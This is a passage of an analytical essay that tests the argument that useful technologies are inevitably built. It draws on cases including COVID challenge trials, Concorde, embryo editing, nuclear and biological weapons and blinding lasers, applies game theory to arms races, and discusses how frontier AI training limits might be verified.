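Vaccine developers usually give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. A challenge trial needs far fewer people because the researchers expose them to the disease. Edward Jenner did this in 1796, when he inoculated a nine-year-old boy and then exposed him to smallpox. Researchers still run challenge trials for diseases such as cholera, typhoid and influenza, though rarely. AI Impacts counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018.

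AI Impacts attributes this rarity to ethical concerns and to the committees that enforce them. Since 1974 American law has required institutional review boards to approve research on people. Congress passed that law after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Boards get blamed when somebody dies in a trial they approved, but not when patients die because they approved a trial too late. Companies can hardly ignore the boards. Korzekwa thinks Pfizer would have lost its standing among doctors, and possibly its business, if it had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics.

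The first proposals for COVID-19 challenge trials came in March 2020. Supporters hoped the trials would replace the last stage of testing and save months. Nearly 40,000 people offered to take part, according to *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021). By the time British researchers applied for approval, they estimated that a young, healthy volunteer had a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying.

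Some opponents thought doctors knew too little about the disease, especially its lasting effects, to infect anyone on purpose. Others feared a death would damage public trust in vaccines. In Cato Unbound's *Challenge Trials and the Flourishing Life* (2021), the philosopher Ben Bramble argued that such trials save lives but make a society less empathetic, and so reduce the well-being that everyone can enjoy.

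If these objections stopped the trials, they led to many deaths. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. But Rosenheck's account of what the institutions did, in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (2022), suggests that ethics was only part of the reason the trials were stopped.

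Pfizer and Moderna began large conventional trials on 27 July 2020. The American government had paid for much of the development and manufacturing in advance, and the virus was spreading so widely that the trials produced results by November. Johnson & Johnson started later and feared that the virus might become too scarce for a conventional trial. It paid for a strain of the virus for a challenge trial, but dropped the plan when its conventional trial of 45,000 people filled easily. The National Institutes of Health also had a strain made, as what its infectious disease chief, Anthony Fauci, called a "Plan C or D", but it was ready only after regulators had authorised the first vaccines.

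Only Britain went ahead with infecting volunteers during the pandemic. Kahn (2020), in *U.K. drug trial will deliberately expose young people to coronavirus*, reported that the government had committed about $44 million. Even with that support, researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, about ten months after the government's Vaccine Taskforce began exploring the idea. That was almost as long as the eleven months it took to develop and test the first vaccines.

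This counts heavily against AI Impacts' estimate of trillions of dollars, which depends on challenge trials being faster. They might have been faster if researchers had prepared a strain in March 2020 with the urgency given to vaccines, and Rosenheck thinks they could probably have manufactured it more quickly. Earlier reluctance to run such trials may also have left fewer people who knew how. Ethical rules have clearly kept challenge trials rare without ending them, and in 2020 most developers had a faster method.

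### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The following year President Kennedy committed the United States to a larger and faster competitor, and the Soviet Union was developing its own, the Tupolev Tu-144. With three government-funded programmes competing, it looked as if no country would drop out.

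The main objection was noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people along its whole route hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, making up to eight booms a day. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Campaigners also attacked the cost of the American airliner and warned that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer. Congress cut off funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land.

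Concorde had by then lost most of its customers. Airlines had held options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973 and others followed. Only British Airways and Air France, then state-owned, flew it regularly, with fourteen aircraft between them. It carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The two airlines retired it in 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months.

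Concorde worked, so it was not useless, and public objection to its noise closed profitable routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But expense explains more of why supersonic passenger flight was abandoned. The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land did not apply over the Atlantic, yet for decades no manufacturer offered a successor there. The Soviet government, which could ignore both noise and profit, also gave up on its supersonic airliner. The competitive advantage was small too, since a country does not overtake its rivals by getting its executives to London in half the time. Air forces, which do gain from speed, kept flying supersonic aircraft throughout.

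The supersonic airliner has been delayed for about half a century and may be close to returning. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic demonstrator, and that June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. Humanity never lost the capability in Bostrom's sense. Airlines stopped selling supersonic flights because too few passengers would pay what they cost.

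### Cloning and editing human embryos

Moral disapproval played a much larger part with human reproductive cloning. To clone an adult mammal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, replace it with the nucleus of one of the adult's body cells, and implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. She was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs.

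Governments reacted within months of the announcement in 1997. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998. Many countries banned human cloning, but the US Congress never did, because its members could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof.

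Meanwhile, scientists removed some of the technical obstacles to human cloning. A team in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, Chinese researchers announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, and companies will clone a customer's dog for around $50,000. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

The restraint on human cloning has lasted nearly thirty years, but there was little temptation to break it. Cloning offers parents a genetic twin of somebody who already exists, and most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor instead. It is also dangerous, since most attempts fail and some cloned animals are born with serious defects. No country would become richer or better armed by cloning its citizens in small numbers. Because risk and low demand also discouraged cloning, we cannot tell how long law and disgust alone would have prevented it.

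Heritable gene editing is a better test because more people might want it. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made such changes far cheaper and easier.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from transmitting the virus by washing his sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and they appeared to vary between cells. A third child with an edited genome was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China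 later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

He Jiankui's experiment is the clearest breach of restraint among these cases. A widely shared norm failed to stop one scientist with a small team and tools that many laboratories owned. But no wave of imitators followed. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he would edit embryos too, but he did not implant any. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country expressly permitted it. Since 2015, Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering applications to do so.

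People have held back from heritable gene editing mostly because they judged it unsafe and wrong, but its limited usefulness also matters. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so only the few with no healthy embryo would need editing. The larger market would be for reducing the risk of common illnesses or choosing traits such as height or intelligence. Both would require reliable changes to many genes at once.

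That prospect now attracts investment. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards heritable editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and said it would first study whether the method could be made safe. The restraint may therefore prove temporary. If some government came to believe that editing would give it a more capable population, the kind of competition Dafoe describes would begin to put pressure on the norm, which never happened with cloning.

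### Inferior technologies and missing records

Sceptics can object that many of Maas's cases, such as early electric cars, are inferior technologies that people dropped for good reasons. A lead-acid battery in 1900 stored perhaps 20 watt-hours per kilogram, against about 12,000 for petrol, so even an engine that wasted nine-tenths of its fuel had a huge advantage in range. It seems unlikely that ideas of masculinity decided which kind of car succeeded.

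Engineering and taste may have influenced each other. Electric cars acquired a feminine image partly because they made short trips and needed no hand crank, and if more people had bought them, companies might have invested more in batteries. But petrol stored so much more energy for its weight than batteries did that extra sales could not have closed the gap quickly. Electric cars returned once lithium-ion batteries had improved enough, as one would expect from Bostrom's conjecture.

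Tokugawa Japan is a doubtful example for a different reason, because its gun ban may not have existed. Noel Perrin's 1979 book popularised the story that the Japanese gave up the gun and returned to the sword. Some historians object that the shoguns licensed and limited the manufacture of guns but did not abolish them. David Howell, for instance, describes how farmers kept large numbers of guns to drive off boar and deer. Japan did neglect military firearms, but it was at peace for most of the period and faced little threat from abroad. When American warships arrived in 1853, it began to rearm. This fits Dafoe's theory well, and gives little reason to hope that a technology can be restrained during an arms race.

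Maas's general reply to sceptics is that the historical record undercounts restraint. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, while proposals rejected early end up in footnotes or go unrecorded. Even when a record survives, later readers may assume that the technology could never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it, so they don't count its rejection as restraint.

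He is right about the bias, but we can't tell from it how many cases are missing. A researcher collecting examples of restraint will also tend to include doubtful ones, which is a bias in the opposite direction. This seems to have happened with electric cars and Tokugawa guns. AI Impacts is more cautious and lists chlorofluorocarbons, airships, nanotechnology, human genetic engineering and fracking only as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

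If premise 1 means literally that every useful technology gets built promptly, one clear exception, such as England's missing sawmills, refutes it despite the shortage of records. Most people who invoke the premise mean the looser claim that useful technologies nearly always get built before long. Testing that claim requires knowing what proportion of useful and possible technologies were built. Historians have a fair idea of how many were built, but nobody knows how many were useful and possible, because that total includes ideas people considered and dropped without writing them down. Neither 160 cases of restraint nor a long list of inventions can therefore establish how often refusal succeeds.

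## Will a rival always go ahead? Nuclear, biological and laser weapons

Cloned babies and supersonic airliners would not have given any country power over another, so refusing them was fairly safe. Refusing a weapon is riskier, and premise 2 of the inevitability argument, that if one actor holds back a rival will not, is most plausible for weapons. Whether it is true depends on what a country would gain by going ahead alone, and a simple game shows how.

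### A game between two rivals

Two hostile countries must each decide whether to develop a new weapon, and neither will learn the other's decision until it is too late to change its own. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both develop it, they spend heavily, end up evenly matched and live in greater danger, so each gets 1. A country that holds back while its rival develops the weapon gets 0.

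That leaves the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. Let p be the probability, in one country's judgement, that its rival will hold back. Holding back then pays 4p on average. If racing against a restrained rival pays 3, racing pays on average

3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

which is less than 4p whenever p is more than one half. A country that thinks its rival more than 50 percent likely to hold back should therefore hold back too. If racing against a restrained rival pays 5, the average becomes 1 + 4p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Both countries should race, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4.

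Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 3 a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The version with a payoff of 5 is a prisoner's dilemma.

In a stag hunt, two countries can end up racing because each expects the other to. Suppose each puts the chance that the other will hold back at 40 percent. The expected payoff is 1.8 for racing and 1.6 for holding back, so both race, and each concludes that it was right about the other. If each had put the chance at 60 percent, the expected payoff would have been 2.2 for racing and 2.4 for holding back, so both would have held back and received 4. Only the beliefs differ between the two cases. Fisher and Severini's charge that belief in inevitability reinforces itself is correct for a stag hunt but not for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race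 even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so reassurance doesn't help unless something also changes the payoffs.

The stag hunt gradually turns into the prisoner's dilemma as T, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, rises. Restraint is best only when p, the probability that the rival shows restraint, is above 1/(5 − T). That threshold is one half when T is 3 and two thirds when T is 3.5. Once T reaches 4, there is no reason to prefer restraint, even if the rival is certain to show it.

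The payoff of 0 for holding back while the rival races also matters. Suppose a strong ally or another weapon protects the country, raising that payoff to 2. If the payoff for racing alone is 3, restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and the country needs no agreement.

Premise 2 amounts to the claim that every important technology is a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can observe the payoffs directly, but we can look at what countries did when they had the chance to arm.

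### The nuclear forecasts

The first years of the nuclear age largely fit premise 2. After 1945 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared danger, and Stalin went on building his own. In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought a Soviet bomb would most likely come by the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one a few months after that estimate. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, recounts this in an essay for Asterisk. He also quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to.

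In March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that without one there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight countries that might acquire the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

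At the end of 1975 there were six nuclear powers, or seven counting India, which had tested what it called a peaceful explosive in 1974. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Of McNamara's eight candidates, four built a bomb, and one of those, South Africa, later gave it up.

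Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, and his forecast applied only if the negotiations failed. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they could still test underground, so the treaty probably doesn't explain why his forecast was so far off. Other forecasters were just as pessimistic. Robichaud cites a review by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who found that the overwhelming majority of studies between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. The forecasters had expected too many countries to want a bomb, although they had also underestimated how fast one determined rival could build one.

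The number of countries that tried to build nuclear weapons depends on the definition. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. A second version of Bleek's summary gives 16 for the number that launched one. Jo and Gartzke, in the codebook for their dataset, do not count Australia, whose work was part of a British project, or Egypt, which never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium.

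By Bleek's count, most of the countries that considered a bomb did not get one, which is evidence against premise 2. But ten of the 17 that committed to a programme succeeded. Those that held back mostly did so before they had invested much. Some of the other seven were forced to stop. Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

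### Why most countries stopped

Technical difficulty explains some of the failures, such as Egypt's, but not why Germany, Japan or Sweden has no bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries (not the same 31 as Bleek's) developed the capacity to build one, and only ten did. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite being much poorer than Germany. Secrecy did not hold for long either, as the next section describes. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) adds that countries with civilian nuclear programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, although the programmes give them useful skills. It attributes this to politics, because a country with reactors faces more obstacles from other governments.

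Robichaud's explanation is that the vast majority of countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. This is surely right for many of them, but it doesn't explain why the advantages were small and the disadvantages large. Alliances are a large part of the reason. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia if they went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. In the terms of the game, an alliance raises the payoff for holding back against a racer from 0 to something tolerable. Japan and West Germany lived next to hostile nuclear powers for decades without building nuclear weapons, which premise 2 would not lead us to expect.

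An ally can also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor. American protection did not stop Britain and France from building bombs, but they did so before the United States made that protection conditional on restraint.

Sanctions have a poor record against countries that have already decided to build nuclear weapons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its nuclear programme, but restored it soon afterwards, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful. Decades of sanctions did not stop North Korea. But this record makes sanctions look weaker than they are, because governments impose them on countries that were not deterred by the threat. It leaves out countries that gave up the idea of nuclear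 weapons because they depended on foreign trade.

Military force has had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. Israel and the United States heavily attacked Iran's nuclear sites in their recent wars with the country, and Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026) reports that the fighting revived calls, especially from hardliners, for Iran to reconsider its policy on nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in parliament and society. In November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the policy had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it. Ghanem's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026) reports that on 5 December he hinted that the policy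 might change.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the hardest explanation to weigh. Countries that had already tested the bomb promised not to pass it on and to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire it, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and kept the right to civilian nuclear power. At first the treaty was weak. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out, and inspectors visited only the sites that governments declared. Iraq, a member, hid a weapons programme from them. Stricter inspection rules followed in the 1990s, and 140 countries have accepted them.

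Most countries that signed early had little wish for a bomb, so we cannot credit the treaty with all their restraint. But it could reassure them about one another. Argentina and Brazil show how much such reassurance can matter, although they achieved it outside the treaty. Both had secret or unsupervised nuclear facilities, and neither had much use for a bomb except to counter the other's. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. Both joined the NPT later in the decade. This looks very much like a stag hunt in which the players found a way to raise p.

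Low demand and alliances explain most of the restraint among rich countries. Technical difficulty and export limits explain more of it among poor ones, and the treaty made it easier for all of them to trust their neighbours. None of this restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, which still had a combined 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. They negotiated limits that kept the race slower than it might have been, but each matched almost every advance the other made. In frontier AI, the United States and China are more like those two rivals than like Sweden, which may be the better comparison for a smaller country choosing whether to build its own frontier model.

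Restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons is also under strain. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired in February. SIPRI expects the world's stock of nuclear warheads, which has been falling since the end of the Cold War, to start rising again.

### Biological weapons

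On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks, including bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was one of the clearest cases of a great power giving up a working weapon while its main rival might keep one. Germs were slow to take effect, depended on the weather, and could infect the side that released them. Nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack, and Nixon reportedly said in private that he would use them to answer a germ attack. Some scientists also warned that if the United States perfected a cheap weapon of mass destruction, poorer countries would benefit most. For Nixon, restraint was therefore worth considerably more than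 0, even if the Soviet Union raced.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its peak, tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western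 governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The breach is strong evidence for premise 2. The United States held back, made the ban international and got its rival to sign, yet the Soviet Union went ahead with its programme for nearly two decades. It is less clear that a different American policy would have stopped this, or that the United States lost much by holding back. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in war, and the American nuclear deterrent remained in place. The programme's main victims were Soviet citizens. This was partly luck, since an accident with smallpox could have killed people all over the world.

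Which of the two games fits depends on why the Soviet leaders did it. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans had hidden their programme. If the leadership thought the same, the two countries were in a stag hunt, and inspections that proved the American stocks were gone might have changed its decision. But Soviet scientists had also told the leadership that genetic engineering would make possible new weapons that no other country had. If that was the motive, the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of American restraint would only have made the advantage look larger. Both motives were probably present, and nobody has a good way to tell which was stronger.

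### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons, which hardly any soldier had yet used. Lasers that measure distances or guide bombs were already common on battlefields, and engineers had learned to build portable ones that could permanently blind a person at long range. The American army was developing a rifle-mounted version, and a Chinese company displayed a portable blinding laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs that year.

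Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then gathered doctors, lawyers and officers to study what the weapons would do, and Human Rights Watch campaigned against them. The United States at first opposed a ban but reversed its position in September 1995. In October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol forbidding laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, as well as their transfer. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted system the same month. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale.

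The United States and China each gave up, without inspections, a weapon that the other could build, so premise 2 fails here. But neither gave up much. A soldier with a rifle can already disable an enemy, and being able to blind enemy soldiers would not have stopped a country's own soldiers from being blinded in return. The protocol still allows armies to use lasers for aiming and measuring, even if these blind somebody by accident, and to use devices that dazzle only temporarily. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding its crew with a laser, which the ban would not cover if the effect was meant to be temporary.

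Timing may also have helped. No army had trained large units around the weapon, and no large industry depended on selling it. If governments had waited ten years, more people would have had something to lose from a ban. The episode is weak evidence about a technology that could bring its owners great wealth or a decisive military advantage.

### What inspectors see

Rivals who arm against each other often end up with the same balance of power they started with, and could have saved the money by agreeing to it in advance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom do this. They argue that fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they want.

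Inspection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Take the version of the game in which racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of 5, and suppose inspectors catch a racer half the time, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating then yields 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3. The restrained side gets 0.5 on average instead of 0, because it can now sometimes respond. With these payoffs, a country does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same.

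Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Success would leave the arming state G better off than it would be after punishment for cheating. The agreement saves the two sides S in total, and the watching state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for payoffs that come a period later, the state keeps its promise if

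[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapon appears or because inspectors detect the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. For example, if λ is 0.2, k is 1, G is 20 and S is 5, the watching state needs to detect at least half of the failed attempts. If λ, the chance of success, rises to 0.25 and the other values stay the same, it needs to detect 73 percent. A country that already has the skills to build a weapon quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

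That sets a minimum for inspection, and the danger to the inspected state sets a maximum. Inspectors who search a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how strong its defences are and where its commanders work. If they learn enough, their government may prefer to attack rather than keep the agreement, and the inspected state will foresee this and refuse to let them in. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was cheating, then in the model the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

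Their leading case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use them to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been better off with an agreement. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. Governments could agree to limit only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

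The three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they are not a random sample. Other historians put more weight on domestic politics or on American hopes of nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to obtain it cheaply. That reply is less convincing when a government expects to win the race outright, because no rival would agree in advance to lose.

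The theory fits the two bans without inspections fairly well. A secret germ programme was tempting, and foreign intelligence services could not see into Soviet laboratories, so the Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Blinding lasers were much less tempting, so the ban on them could work with little monitoring. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because it feared that inspections would expose the secrets of its biological defence work and its drug companies.

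### Telling weapons from civilian technology

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, developed a related theory about technologies with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two kinds of use apart, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more to rule out cheating when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. They classified 24 weapon technologies in this way and compared the results with the agreements that governments reached or failed to reach.

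| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements come most easily | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the same Soviet rockets and launch sites served both the space programme and the nuclear forces. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s nuclear missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections,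 and the two sides agreed on limits.

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the list of forbidden weapons to include the American Space Shuttle.

Nuclear technology is also hard to classify as civilian or military, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that IAEA inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they accepted inspection because it would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

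Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category for arms control, with drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian AI systems look alike from outside but differ in their code. Inspecting that code could expose weapons and commercial products that have nothing to do with the agreement, because so many of them will contain AI. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments will find it impossible to agree on verifiable limits to military AI, even once its effects become clearer. They recommend rules about behaviour instead, because other countries can observe its effects. Under such rules, however, nobody can respond to a violation until it has done damage.

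Vaynman and Volpe's evidence for this category is thin. It contains only five technologies, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce an agreement, though an unreliable one. A more serious objection is that the argument depends on what the agreement prohibits. Inspectors would have to tell military AI from civilian AI if an agreement banned only the military kind, but not if it limited all training above a certain amount of computing power, because the same limit would apply to an army and a bank. They would instead need to find large groups of chips and check how much training was done on them. Robichaud also regards computing power as the likely counterpart of enriched uranium and plutonium, since governments can locate the data centres that train large models. Vaynman and Volpe's list leaves out components such as microprocessors, so their comparison does not test whether governments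 could control AI through its chips.

The objection is convincing for large training runs but less so for research. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint. He cites an estimate that developers found about half of the new methods in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. A government could therefore comply with an agreement on large training runs while its researchers quietly learned how to train stronger models with less computing power.

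Scher offers two reasons why that might not be fatal. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need so many chips that others could detect them. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable models, so intelligence services would know whom to watch. But he adds that AI systems may soon do most of this research, and they are far easier to copy and hide than people.

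Inspecting the data centres would still run into Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a building that trains one company's model may also process another company's records or a government's secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and tell the inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. The inspectors would need to be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Such an agreement would also give up the civilian benefits of more capable models, which a ban on military uses alone would keep. Governments would therefore accept it only if they feared those models more than they wanted them.

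## Can information be contained? Machines, bomb designs and encryption

Premise 3 of the inevitability argument is that nobody can contain information, and model weights are information. Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they count missile silos. Governments and companies have often tried to contain information, and in the cases most like model weights it nearly always got out. But having the information didn't always mean being able to use it. Some recipients could use it the same day, while others needed years or never managed it.

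### British textile machines

Between 1695 and 1799 Parliament passed ten major laws to keep skilled workers and machinery in Britain. As Jeremy recounts in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), they covered textiles, metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and several other trades. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. In Ireland, an act of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for enticing a textile worker abroad, and a £200 fine and forfeiture of the tools for exporting textile tools. Legislators apparently considered losing a worker more serious than losing tools.

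The spread of three spinning machines suggests they were right. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, a fairly simple hand-powered machine, in 1770. By 1775 Christopher Tully and Joseph Hague, who had sailed from Liverpool the year before, had each built one in Philadelphia. A local magazine had also printed a picture of Tully's. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 was far more complicated. Somebody got one to Philadelphia in 1783, but Hague could not put it together.

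The third machine was Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769. Americans tried for years to copy it. One Philadelphia version had two pairs of rollers where Arkwright's had four, which limited how finely it could draw out the cotton. Samuel Slater succeeded because he had served his apprenticeship with one of Arkwright's partners. Jeremy traces Slater's decision to leave Derbyshire to a newspaper report that Pennsylvania was rewarding immigrants who built textile machines. Slater reached New York in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had water frames spinning cotton in Rhode Island, 21 years after the patent.

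Manufacturers questioned by a parliamentary committee in 1824 still disagreed about what someone needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay, the leading London engineer, thought the French could build the latest machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Mill owners from Manchester and Glasgow replied that copyists needed a full-size machine, and that even a scale model was not enough. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, who had pioneered precision machine tools, overestimated rivals who did not yet have them.

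We cannot credit the bans with the whole 21 years. Americans could buy cheap British cloth, they fought a war of independence during the period, and Jeremy attributes the timing to markets and technical difficulties as well as to the law. Skilled mechanics would have been scarce in America without any ban. Enforcement was also poor, because customs officers could not easily tell mechanics from farmers. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) quotes Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who left England with his tools. Officials in Boston asked him how he had done so without swearing a false oath, and they laughed when he recited a satirical verse that blamed the oath on whoever demanded it.

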